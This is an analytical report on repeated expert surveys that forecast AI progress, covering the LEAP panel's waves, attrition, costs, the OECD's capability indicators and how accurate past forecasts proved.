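| LEAP, wave 10 | 16 June to 7 July 2026 | by 5 August 2026 | at most 7 weeks | 1.4 times |

LEAP's organisers became faster with practice. They released the results of the first three waves together, along with a long paper on their methods, and later published each wave separately. Ten waves by July 2026 is slightly fewer than one a month, but the gaps have been shrinking. Waves started an average of 47 days apart between the second and fourth waves, 38 days apart between the fourth and eighth, and 28 or 29 days apart after that. The organisers can keep up this pace because they don't wait for one wave's results before starting the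 next. Wave 9 had been open for two weeks when they published the results of wave 8.

Fast publication risks misleading readers, because most see only the short summary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the blog post on wave 5, published on 23 February 2026, left out important nuance from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in how the results are presented, because it maintains the list of superforecasters from which LEAP recruits, and the post was about when AI would outperform them. But an organiser who publishes every month has less time to check how readers will interpret each summary.

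### Events that overtake a wave

Even a six-week delay in publishing results can be too long. In wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panel members forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, so AI had reached the level forecast for 2030 before the forecast was published. The score is based on very few problems (a reader commenting on the post counted 5 correct answers out of 15), but it still made the median forecast for 2026 obsolete.

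News can also arrive in the middle of a wave. When wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The published median combines answers given before this result with answers from the last three days, when panel members could have known about it.

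Organisers could deal with this by recording the date of each answer and reporting early and late answers separately after a major announcement. They could also shorten the wave, which in LEAP's recent surveys has stayed open for about three weeks, but a one-week wave would exclude anyone travelling or facing a deadline that week.

A shorter wave would not have helped with wave 9. In one question, respondents forecast when American, British or EU authorities would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the wave closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released. Even so, the news might have changed many people's answers, and readers of the results could not tell by how much.

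### Monthly waves and repeated questions

A monthly survey doesn't necessarily repeat its questions every month. Each LEAP wave has five or six forecasting questions, usually on a new theme, such as science, robotics or security. The organisers first updated a question from wave 1 in wave 8, about nine months later. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow more than fivefold in that time.

LEAP's format has room for about 60 to 72 questions in a year of 12 waves. If the organisers asked every question four times a year, they could cover only 15 to 18 subjects. A compromise would be to ask ten core questions every quarter, which would use 40 places and leave 20 to 32 for new subjects.

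They chose to repeat the question about AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level, to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought it closer to the experts'. The public's average barely changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

The change in the experts' average forecast is small compared with the differences between experts. In wave 8, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for level 7 or below. These figures imply a standard deviation of at least about 1.1 levels, which combines each expert's own uncertainty with disagreement between experts. If disagreement accounts for about half of the variance, as it does across LEAP's other forecasts, the standard deviation between experts is about 0.8 of a level, four times the change in the average.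 An expert with average views in spring 2026 would have expected a larger impact than about 60% of the experts did the previous summer.

The rise is probably still real. About a quarter of participants moved up or down by more than a level, which suggests that individual changes had a standard deviation of around 0.9. The panel had only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 people who answered both times were experts. The standard error of the experts' average change is then about 0.06, and the rise is about three times that.

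The same answers look more dramatic when summarised another way. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" (level 8) the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. An expert who had put 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 would count towards this rise after moving only a few points from level 7 to level 8. An organiser should therefore choose the main summary before seeing the results and use it in every wave.

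If the experts' average rises by 0.20 in nine months, it rises by about 0.02 in a month, which is too little for LEAP to detect. Asking this question every month would use up the panel's time and mostly record random variation, so twice a year is probably enough. A question about what AI can do in software today needs to be asked again at least every quarter, because the right answer changes quickly.

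### How a panel shrinks

The loss of panel members from one wave to the next is called attrition, and small losses add up quickly. If a panel starts with N members and a share r of them returns each time, the number left after k more waves is

N × r^k

The table applies this to LEAP's 339 experts. Thirty-six monthly waves would cover the three years the organisers plan to run the panel.

| Share who return each time | Left after 12 more waves | Left after 36 more waves |
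|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 236 |
| 98% | 266 | 164 |
| 95% | 183 | 53 |

If 98% of members stay from each wave to the next, the panel loses about a fifth of its members in 12 waves. At 95%, it loses almost half, and after three years it is too small to compare four professions with each other. An organiser who looks only at the latest wave might see little difference between losing 2% and losing 5%.

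LEAP's actual losses are harder to work out because the published figures conflict. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. The separate report on wave 2 counts 277 experts. If that was a 23% fall, about 360 experts answered the first wave, but only 339 answered any of the first three. The two publications presumably count completed surveys differently. If 277 and 339 are both right, the number fell by at most 18% between the first two waves.

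A panel could plausibly lose many people early and fewer later, because people learn what taking part involves only by doing it. In LEAP's first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, not counting time spent reading other pages. This was slightly more than the organisers had estimated. An organiser could treat the first wave as a trial and count only those who return for the second as panel members. The panel would then be counted as smaller, but its later size would be more predictable.

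The repeated question gives a rough idea of retention since then. Given the number who answered wave 2 and the total size of the panel, between about 335 and 399 experts and superforecasters must have answered wave 1. The 264 who answered both wave 1 and wave 8 are 66% to 79% of that original group, which implies that an average of 94% to 97% returned for each new wave. Some of the others may have skipped wave 8 without leaving the panel, so permanent losses could be lower.

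Attrition can also change the balance of a panel. From the second wave to the third, LEAP's completed surveys fell by 1.7% among economists, 4.7% among computer scientists, 5.3% among industry staff and 7.2% among policy researchers. If these rates continued for 12 waves, the panel would keep 81% of its economists but only 41% of its policy researchers. However, the declines amount to about one economist and seven policy researchers, and a few busy weeks at one think tank could explain the difference. Organisers should check whether such a pattern persists over several waves before acting on it.

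Replacing lost members takes many invitations because so few people accept. At 95% retention, LEAP would need 156 new experts after 12 waves, which would take about 2,200 new invitations at the 7% acceptance rate of its first recruitment drive. At 98% retention, it would need about 1,000 invitations, so keeping an existing member is usually worth a good deal of effort.

Someone who has forecast AI progress every month for two years has probably thought about it more than most of their colleagues, and may no longer represent them. New members also help the organiser check for this. If 50 newcomers give answers that match those of the long-standing members, there is less reason to worry. The organiser should report the newcomers' answers separately at first.

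### What keeps people answering

Experiments on retention have mostly used ordinary online participants. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* describes one with 1,798 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The researchers asked everyone to complete five sessions, and randomly varied the pay and the time between sessions. 80% of people completed all five when the sessions were one week apart, compared with 50% when they were four weeks apart.

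This seems to favour frequent surveys, but the weekly group finished in four weeks, while the four-weekly group took 16. The results imply that about 95% of the weekly group returned each time, compared with 84% of the four-weekly group. If the weekly sessions had continued for 16 weeks and people had kept dropping out at the same rate, 41% of that group would have been left, compared with the 50% who remained in the four-weekly group. Shorter gaps therefore help an organiser who wants a fixed number of waves, while one who wants to keep the same people for three years may do better with fewer waves.

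Retention did not differ significantly between participants paid £6 an hour, £9 an hour, and £9 an hour plus a bonus for completing every session. These amounts are close together, so the result doesn't show that an organiser could stop paying. Unlike AI Impacts' experiment with $50 payments, this comparison covered only people who had already joined, so money may matter more for recruiting people than for keeping them.

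The strongest predictor of retention was earlier experience on Prolific. People with regular routines were also slightly more likely to finish. A long-running panel may therefore fill up with people who like answering surveys. A panel of AI experts could end up keeping mostly those who enjoy forecasting or have unusually predictable working weeks, and would probably lose the heads of busy laboratories.

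Nobody has published a similar experiment on LEAP's experts, who are better paid and harder to replace than Prolific users. The organisers pay for each completed survey, so a member who misses a month loses only that month's fee and can easily return. They also take question suggestions from respondents, which may help to keep people interested. The organisers could run a simple test by randomly assigning half of the panel to answer every month and the other half every second month. After a year, they could compare how many people remained in each half and how many useful answers each half had provided.

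### Two long-running surveys of economists

Economists have kept similar surveys going for much longer. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected quarterly predictions for the American economy since 1968. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research ran it at first. By 1990 participation had dwindled, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took over and recruited new members. About 30 to 50 forecasters now usually take part. The survey was still running in August 2026, when Econbrowser's *Forecasts and Nowcasts* (2026) charted its latest results.

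This survey has several advantages that an AI survey lacks. Many of its members forecast the economy for a living, so they can often submit numbers they have already produced for an employer. The main questions stay the same, and the definitions of growth and inflation change little. Official statistics also show within months how accurate the short-term forecasts were. An AI researcher answering LEAP's questions usually has no existing forecasts to submit, and may have to wait until 2040 to learn how accurate the new ones were.

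A quarterly interval also suits economic growth, because the government publishes the main figures every quarter. Between surveys, economists use nowcasts, estimates of current growth that a statistical model updates as new data arrive. Econbrowser's chart shows the August survey alongside two nowcasts dated 14 August, from the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and New York. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes an attempt to do something similar for AI risk, using language models to produce forecasts that update automatically.

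The University of Chicago's Clark Center limits the work for its panel members by keeping each survey short. Since the early 2010s, it has regularly sent a fixed group of prominent American economists a few short statements about economic policy. Members say how strongly they agree or disagree with each one, rate their own confidence and can add a comment. A member who knows the subject can do this in minutes.

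The Center publishes the answers under the members' names, and readers can see who didn't answer. This probably encourages people to reply, and it gives them a public platform in return for their time. The Survey of Professional Forecasters keeps individual forecasts anonymous. Both approaches have lasted, but only anonymity would suit AI company staff who worry about revealing their employer's secrets.

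The Center also runs longer surveys. In March 2026, soon after oil reached $100 a barrel, the Kent Clark Center (2026) asked economists how much their forecasts for inflation and growth would change if the price stayed there for the rest of the year. It also asked about other ways the war in Iran could affect the American economy. These were the eighth, ninth and tenth questions, and each received 47 responses, so respondents were evidently not quitting partway through.

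The Chicago panel quickly shows what leading economists think about a current dispute, but it mostly uses new statements each time. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is a better model for measuring change because it repeats its main questions every quarter. So far, LEAP has been more like the Chicago panel in that its subjects change, though its questions take much longer to answer. LEAP's organisers invited members of the Chicago panel to join, so the two compete for some of the same people's time.

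### The OECD's plan for a monthly survey

*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) proposed a monthly survey of an expert panel modelled on Chicago's, two years after the OECD had doubted that a large repeated survey was feasible. The panel would review important statements about what AI can do. The OECD planned to recruit the experts during 2025 and start the survey in 2026. The panel would cover abilities that public benchmarks don't test, and give early warning when researchers began working on problems that had been too hard for the field.

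This plan avoids much of what went wrong in 2022. Rating a few statements takes far less time than judging a long test question by question. The OECD also already had a network of experts. Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists had helped develop its indicators, and 25 researchers had reviewed them. Together they would form a panel about as large as the group that answered the Clark Center's survey in March 2026, though not all of them are AI specialists.

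A serious weakness of short statements is that experts can interpret them differently. Given the statement "AI can hold a conversation as well as most adults", one expert might think of a five-minute typed chat and another of a noisy dinner with six people. The numeracy ratings went wrong this way in 2021, and a monthly survey leaves little time to discuss definitions. The OECD could reduce the problem by thoroughly testing a small set of statements and repeating them, but it would then have less freedom than the Chicago panel to take up new subjects.

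It is unclear whether the survey ever started. In early 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed two priorities for the project that year: updating the indicators from the latest public evidence, and linking AI's abilities to the tasks and skills that jobs require. The expert survey was not among them. The OECD may have postponed it or left it out of a short announcement, but neither priority depends on a monthly panel.

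## What a round costs in money and expert time

None of the three programmes appears to have published a full budget, but their organisers have reported what they paid respondents, some have reported how long the work took, and funders have announced several grants. A simple model can turn these figures into rough yearly costs, though most of its staff costs are guesses.

### A simple cost model

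The yearly cost of a repeated survey is

fixed cost + waves × (design and analysis + completed responses × (honorarium + recruitment and handling))

The fixed cost is what organisers pay each year however many waves they run, such as core staff and survey software. Software can be expensive to build, but later surveys can reuse it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much of this work, recommended about $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute's early research, which included developing a forecasting platform. Running more waves lowers the fixed cost per wave. A fixed cost of $240,000 a year comes to $120,000 per wave with two waves a year and $20,000 with 12.

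Design and analysis covers the work on each wave that doesn't depend on the number of respondents. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, got ethics approval and preregistered their analysis plan. Repeating questions makes this work cheaper, and 32 of their 39 AI tasks were the same as in 2022. LEAP's organisers save less because most of their waves have a new theme, and they have to write resolution criteria and find past data for each new question.

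The honorarium doesn't fall with repetition. It may even have to rise if panel members get bored.

Recruitment and handling covers finding, inviting, reminding and paying people, and checking their answers. For a meeting in person, it also includes flights and hotels. The recruitment part is

invitations per recruit × cost per invitation ÷ responses from each recruit

The largest saving from using a panel is in recruitment. LEAP's organisers invited about 14 people for each one who took part. If an invitation costs $10 in staff time, each recruit costs about $140. That comes to about $12 per response if the recruit answers 12 waves, compared with $140 per response if organisers recruit new people for every wave.

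The cost of processing responses falls more slowly. In LEAP's first three waves, participants wrote 1.7 million words to explain their forecasts. That is about 570,000 words per wave, which would take one person 38 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The 2023 conference survey had little text to read, but its organisers still had to clean the data. They checked 17,793 answers about when AI would reach various milestones and removed roughly 1,350, mostly because they were incomplete or logically impossible. Organisers can reuse the cleaning code in the next wave.

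### Time and pay per response

| Respondents | Payment | Median time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| LEAP superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| LEAP members of the public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |
| Conference authors, 2023 | $50 | 16 minutes (estimate) | $188 |

The hourly rates for LEAP are probably overestimates, because the times Murphy and colleagues recorded leave out reading on other pages. An expert who spent another 20 minutes reading elsewhere would have earned $156 an hour. LEAP's accuracy and writing prizes are additional to these payments.

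Superforecasters spent twice as long as experts for half the pay, or a quarter of the hourly rate. They also wrote more, with 47% of their explanations over 100 words long, compared with 25% of the experts'. They may accept the lower rate because they forecast by choice and often for pleasure.

LEAP's surveys are long by the standards of opinion research. The Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a regular survey of the American public, aims to take 10 to 15 minutes. The conference surveys take about as long. In 2022, AI Impacts told respondents to expect about 15 minutes.

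The OECD paid each expert EUR 800, but its questionnaire took much longer. At the 2016 meeting's pace of about eight and a half minutes per question, its 20 science questions would have taken an expert nearly three hours. That is roughly EUR 280 an hour, so the fee was high mostly because the task was long.

### What funders have paid

Open Philanthropy recommended $345,000 to AI Impacts for its expert survey. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* dates the award to August 2023, two months before that year's survey. If all 2,778 respondents claimed their $50 reward, the rewards cost about $139,000, or 40% of the grant. That would have left $206,000 for staff, software and other expenses.

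The grant is only a rough guide to the survey's full cost. Grace and colleagues also received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts had separate grants for its general work, including $620,000 that Open Philanthropy listed for 2023, and these may have paid for some of the staff time. For the previous edition, the FTX Foundation's Future Fund offered up to $250,000 to rerun the 2016 survey, analyse the answers and publish the results.

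LEAP's finances are harder to work out. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel, or about $535,000 a year. In wave 2, the flat fees for 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public came to about $59,000. LEAP ran roughly ten waves in its first year, and ten waves of that size would cost about $592,000 in fees. Half the grant would not have covered that, let alone staff.

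Other money must have filled the gap. Murphy and colleagues name a second funder, Craig Falls, without giving an amount. The Forecasting Research Institute also has a much larger grant of $10,080,000 from Open Philanthropy, over three years from February 2025, but it supports research across the whole organisation.

Three smaller grants to the same institute help to show what question writing and discussion cost:

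- Open Philanthropy recommended $125,000 for a three-month project to turn possible "red lines" for advanced AI into precise tests and forecast the results. This is about $42,000 a month.
- The follow-up project, on tests of whether AI has reached particular dangerous abilities, received $358,850 from Open Philanthropy.
- Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for a project in which superforecasters, AI specialists and others who disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI would discuss their reasons and make forecasts.

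Budgets for structured expert elicitation in other fields are also hard to find. The nearest figures are the Future Fund's grants of $250,000 to launch Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects the views of academics in many fields, and $2 million to launch the Swift Centre, which employs a team of forecasters. Neither figure shows what a single elicitation costs.

Open Philanthropy is the main funder of both LEAP and the conference survey. If it lost interest, both series could stop within a few years, even if the experts were willing to continue. A government that relies on these surveys may want to pay for part of them.

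### Three designs side by side

The model makes it possible to compare three designs, each based on one of the programmes:

- Twelve specialists rate 20 test questions twice a year for EUR 800 each time, and discuss them in a three-hour online meeting.
- A panel of 300 experts answers a 44-minute survey every month at LEAP's rate of pay.
- A survey of conference authors collects 2,800 responses once a year for $50 each.

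The honoraria in the table come from the real programmes. The other costs are assumptions, based on $12,000 for a month of staff time (including overheads) and an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

| | 12 specialists, twice a year | 300 panel members, monthly | 2,800 authors, once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $36,000 | $216,000 | $36,000 |
| Design and analysis per wave | $48,000 | $36,000 | $96,000 |
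| Honorarium per response | EUR 800 ($920) | $167 | $50 |
| Recruitment and handling per response | $150 | $25 | $12 |
| Total honoraria per year | EUR 19,200 ($22,000) | $600,000 | $140,000 |
| **Total cost per year** | **$158,000** | **$1.34 million** | **$306,000** |
| Cost per response | $6,570 | $372 | $109 |
| Expert hours per year | about 140 | 2,640 | about 750 |

These totals could easily be wrong by a third, but they fit the little that is known about real budgets. The estimate for the conference survey is slightly below AI Impacts' $345,000 grant. The panel's staff costs would pay for four or five full-time people, which seems reasonable. LEAP's first report had 23 authors, 11 of whom worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, presumably not all full-time on LEAP.

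The 12 specialists receive only 14% of the money spent on their design. Most of the rest pays staff to prepare the materials, run the meetings and interpret the discussion. Baret and colleagues similarly write that working regularly with even a small group would take far more time and money than the OECD team had first believed. Doubling the specialists' fee to EUR 1,600 would add only $22,000 a year, which would be well worth paying if it attracted better-informed people.

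The panel costs more than four times as much as the conference survey, but it provides 12 sets of results a year instead of one. Running the conference survey every month would cost about $3.3 million, even if there were enough authors to answer it.

### The OECD's task, every month, with 300 specialists

An ambitious government might want the detail of the OECD's ratings together with LEAP's size and frequency. The honoraria alone would cost

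300 × 12 × EUR 800 = EUR 2.88 million a year

With the panel's fixed and handling costs, and $48,000 per wave for design and analysis, the total comes to about $4.2 million, three times the cost of the LEAP-style panel. Almost 80% of the total goes to the experts.

A large government could find this money more easily than the experts. At the response rates of the OECD's 2022 trial, an organiser offering an honorarium would have to approach nearly 2,000 suitable specialists to get 300 completed questionnaires, and the OECD's team had found only 170 of them. Those who finished the trial had agreed to do the work once, whereas twelve waves a year would take each person about 34 hours, nearly a full working week.

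The honoraria look modest at the interval the OECD had in mind. A wave with 300 specialists would cost EUR 240,000, or EUR 120,000 a year if run every two years and EUR 48,000 a year if run every five. Baret and colleagues are right that paying large samples is costly, but an intergovernmental organisation could probably have afforded it. The shortage of willing specialists and the staff time needed to find them better explain the OECD's doubts.

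An organiser could also save money by giving each specialist only a quarter of the questions. Paying each specialist EUR 200 per wave for five questions would reduce the monthly survey's honoraria to EUR 720,000 a year, and each question would still get 75 ratings. Each specialist would spend about 45 minutes per wave, similar to a LEAP member. This looks like the most practical way to get detailed ratings often, if the organiser can find 300 people who know enough about several branches of AI.

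### Which assumptions matter most

One way to test the model is to double each assumption in turn and see how much the total rises.

| Assumption doubled | 12 specialists | 300-member panel | 2,800 authors | OECD task, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of waves | +77% | +84% | +88% | +95% |
| Responses per wave | +16% | +52% | +57% | +81% |
| Honorarium | +14% | +45% | +46% | +79% |
| Design and analysis | +61% | +32% | +31% | +14% |
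| Fixed cost | +23% | +16% | +12% | +5% |
| Recruitment and handling | +2% | +7% | +11% | +2% |

The number of waves always affects cost most, because it multiplies everything except the fixed cost. An organiser who needs to save money should first ask whether every wave is necessary. Running the 300-member panel quarterly would reduce its yearly cost from $1.34 million to about $590,000, although recruitment would cost more per response.

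After that, staff work on design and analysis matters most for a small survey, while the number of responses and the honorarium matter most for a large one.

Some of these figures vary much more than others in real surveys, which doubling each one doesn't show. Staff costs might be half or twice the assumed amount. The honoraria in the three programmes range from $50 to about $920, a factor of 18. The monthly panel would cost about $920,000 a year with a $50 fee and about $4 million with the OECD's fee. The fee depends mainly on how long the task takes, so the length of the questionnaire is the most important budget decision for a large panel. Ten extra minutes at LEAP's hourly rate would add about $136,000 a year.

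Recruitment has little effect on any of the totals, but this is slightly misleading because they are calculated as if an organiser could always find another expert at the same price. In a small field, the last 50 recruits may cost far more than the first 50, and some experts may refuse at any price.

### What expert hours cost the field

Experts could spend their survey hours on research, and the honoraria don't fully account for that lost time. A monthly panel of 300 takes 2,640 hours a year, or about one and a half researchers working full-time. The conference survey takes less than half a researcher-year, and giving the OECD's task to 300 specialists every month would take nearly six researcher-years.

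For a field with tens of thousands of researchers, a year and a half of work is a small loss. It matters more when the panelists' time is unusually valuable. If an hour of a leading researcher's time is worth $500 to the rest of the field, the panel's hours are worth $1.32 million, more than twice what the organiser pays for them. The experts or their employers absorb the difference. This subsidy won't appear in any budget, but it is a good reason to keep questionnaires short and leave out questions whose answers nobody will use.

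Each panel member spends about nine hours a year on the survey, which most people could manage. The burden grows if several organisations approach the same people. Joining five similar panels would take 44 hours a year, and many people would start to refuse long before that point. Organisers could avoid this by sharing a panel or by letting other researchers add a few questions to an existing survey.

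### Pay at the leading AI companies

Someone paid $1 million a year, including shares, earns about $570 per working hour. At that rate, LEAP's 44-minute survey takes about $417 worth of their time, and the organisers pay $167.

Matching such salaries by paying all 300 panel members $417 per survey would add $900,000 a year to the cost of the panel, an increase of about two-thirds. Paying the higher fee only to industry staff, about a quarter of the panel, would add $225,000. The cheapest option would be to pay it only to staff at the companies that build the most advanced models. LEAP had 20 members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia in its first three waves, and paying 20 such people $417 would add $60,000.

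Paying experts different rates could cause resentment. A professor who learns that a better-paid colleague in industry receives more than twice as much for the same survey may well leave the panel. LEAP already pays superforecasters less than experts, so different rates are possible, but those are separate groups on its panel.

It is also unclear how many more company employees a higher fee would recruit. The 20 who joined did so at the ordinary rate, so they presumably had other reasons for taking part. For someone on a very high salary, $417 may be no more persuasive than $167. An organiser could test this by offering the higher fee to a random half of the company staff on the next invitation list. If 200 people received each offer and the higher fee raised participation from 3.5% to 7%, seven more people would join. They would be useful to the panel, but the difference would be too small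 to show reliably that the fee had caused it.

### What the information is worth to a government

A survey is worth paying for if it leads to better decisions. Its expected value is roughly

chance that it changes a decision × gain from the better decision

Suppose a government plans to spend $500 million on retraining workers, and knowing more about AI could make the programme $50 million more valuable. A panel that costs $1.34 million a year pays for itself if it has at least a 2.7% chance of producing that gain, and most officials would probably accept those odds.

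This calculation is too generous, because the government could get some of the same information more cheaply from tests of AI systems or a small group of advisers. If these would have led to the same improvement nine times out of ten, the panel makes a difference only in the remaining tenth of cases. Its chance of prompting the change would then have to be about 27%, which is much harder to believe. A government shouldn't pay for a large panel just to confirm what it could have learned from a dozen specialists for $158,000.

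Sharing the cost makes a large survey easier to justify. Once the organiser publishes the results, any government can use them at no extra cost. If ten governments with similar decisions to make split the cost, each pays $134,000, and the required chance falls back to 2.7%. But each government would be tempted to let the others pay, which is one argument for running the survey through an organisation like the OECD.

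Frequent waves are more valuable when officials can act on them quickly. An education ministry that sets its budget once a year has little use for 12 waves, and one wave shortly before the budget might be just as useful. A regulator that has to respond to new AI systems within weeks could use monthly results if the questions concern decisions it is about to make. Accuracy matters in both cases, because a survey that persuades officials to make a worse decision harms the public beyond the money spent on it.

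## Whether the judgements turn out to be right

A survey can improve decisions only if the experts' answers are reasonably accurate. Organisers can check ratings of present AI within days by giving the same questions to an AI system and marking its answers. To check a forecast, they have to wait for the outcome, which may take years.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an expert gives an event a 60% chance and it happens, the score is

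(0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.36. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25.

Experts get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. An expert who believes an event has a 60% chance of happening, and reports 60%, can expect an average score of 0.24. If the same expert reports 90% to look decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.33. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

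Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score for LEAP's questions about probabilities. When members give a range, the penalty for each figure depends on whether it is above or below the outcome. One such figure is the value that a member thinks the outcome has a 75% chance of staying below. A figure that is 10 points too low is penalised three times as heavily as one that is 10 points too high. Under both methods, members do best by reporting what they believe.

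LEAP's accuracy prizes depend on these scores, which the organisers first adjust for the difficulty of each question. Answering an extra question never reduces a member's chance of winning. However, prizes can remove the incentive to forecast honestly that a proper scoring rule creates. If only the top few forecasters win, a member may do better by gambling on extreme answers, because cautious forecasts rarely win. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and left the full details of their method for a later publication. Prizes are also a weak incentive for questions about 2040, since nobody can win one for 15 years.

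Deciding what happened can take a lot of work. LEAP's organisers have promised to consult five specialist mathematicians to settle one of its mathematics questions. If the owners of a benchmark change its problems, the organisers plan to pay for a test on the original set. They also had to drop a question about AI in American classrooms from their analysis because forecasters interpreted it in opposing ways.

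### The OECD's check against GPT-3.5

In 2023, the OECD compared its experts' ratings with the performance of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The comparison covered 16 of the 20 PISA science questions that the experts had rated in 2022. GPT-3.5 solved 12 of the 16, including every question at the two easiest levels.

If an average rating above 50% counts as a prediction that AI would succeed, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions.

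| | Experts' average above 50% | Experts' average below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 solved the question | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 failed | 2 | 2 |

The experts were not far off on the three mismatches. They gave an average rating of 47% to the question that GPT-3.5 unexpectedly solved, and 55% and 62% to the two it unexpectedly failed.

Sixteen questions are too few to support the OECD's conclusion that experts can correctly assess the state of the art in AI. Someone who predicted that AI would solve every question would have been right 12 times, only one fewer than the experts. If the three ratings below 50% had been assigned to questions at random, there would have been about a 14% chance that at least two fell on the four questions GPT-3.5 failed. The experts may also have simply given lower ratings to harder questions, which a science teacher with no knowledge of AI could have done.

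The ratings and the test also measured slightly different things. The experts imagined a well-funded team with up to a year to adapt existing techniques, whereas GPT-3.5 was a general model that nobody had adapted to PISA. Its correct answers show that AI could solve those questions, but a team with a year to work might have solved some of the questions it got wrong. In the OECD's own tests, GPT models' success rate on a set of PISA science tasks rose from 65% in March 2022 to 85% a year later.

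Another risk is that GPT-3.5 did well because its training data included the questions, all of which the OECD had published years earlier. Its score would then overstate how well it could answer new science questions.

The check shows that the experts were not wildly wrong about a mostly text-based test in 2022, but not whether they could have rated AI accurately on pictures or robotics, or whether experts can accurately rate the much stronger models of 2026. An organiser could get better evidence by adding unpublished test questions to every wave and testing current systems on them. With 100 questions and 80% agreement, the standard error would be 4 points, compared with about 10 points for the OECD's 16 questions.

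### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence on how well experts forecast AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, and that September they published a review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

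Four of the outcomes concerned what AI could do. Three were results on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for the results AI reached.

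| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50%.

The four surprises were all in the same direction, but they were not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. A forecaster who underestimated language models would probably have been wrong about all four. If the results had been independent, the experts' figures would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. If the results always came together, the chance of all four would be no lower than the chance of the least likely one, which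 was 8.6% for the experts. The true figure lies between these extremes. The tournament is good evidence that forecasters underestimated language models, but much weaker evidence that experts always underestimate AI.

The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors about AI. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount. Building physical plants takes money and permits, whereas a new AI model can raise a benchmark score as soon as it is released. An official who corrected for the AI errors by moving every forecast earlier might therefore be wrong about robots, power stations or the use of AI at work.

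Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median forecast did slightly better than assuming no change, but not better than extending the trend. An expensive survey should beat such simple rules, though many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving figures, which suit them. Assuming no change would have forecast the AI benchmarks very badly.

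### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's organisers do not appear to have published an accuracy report, so its accuracy has to be judged from individual questions. The table covers four questions about AI capabilities for which the median expert's forecast can already be checked against events.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by the end of 2030, 60% by the end of 2040 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
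| Best score on FrontierMath | 31% by the end of 2025 | 29% in August 2025, about 40% in December |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

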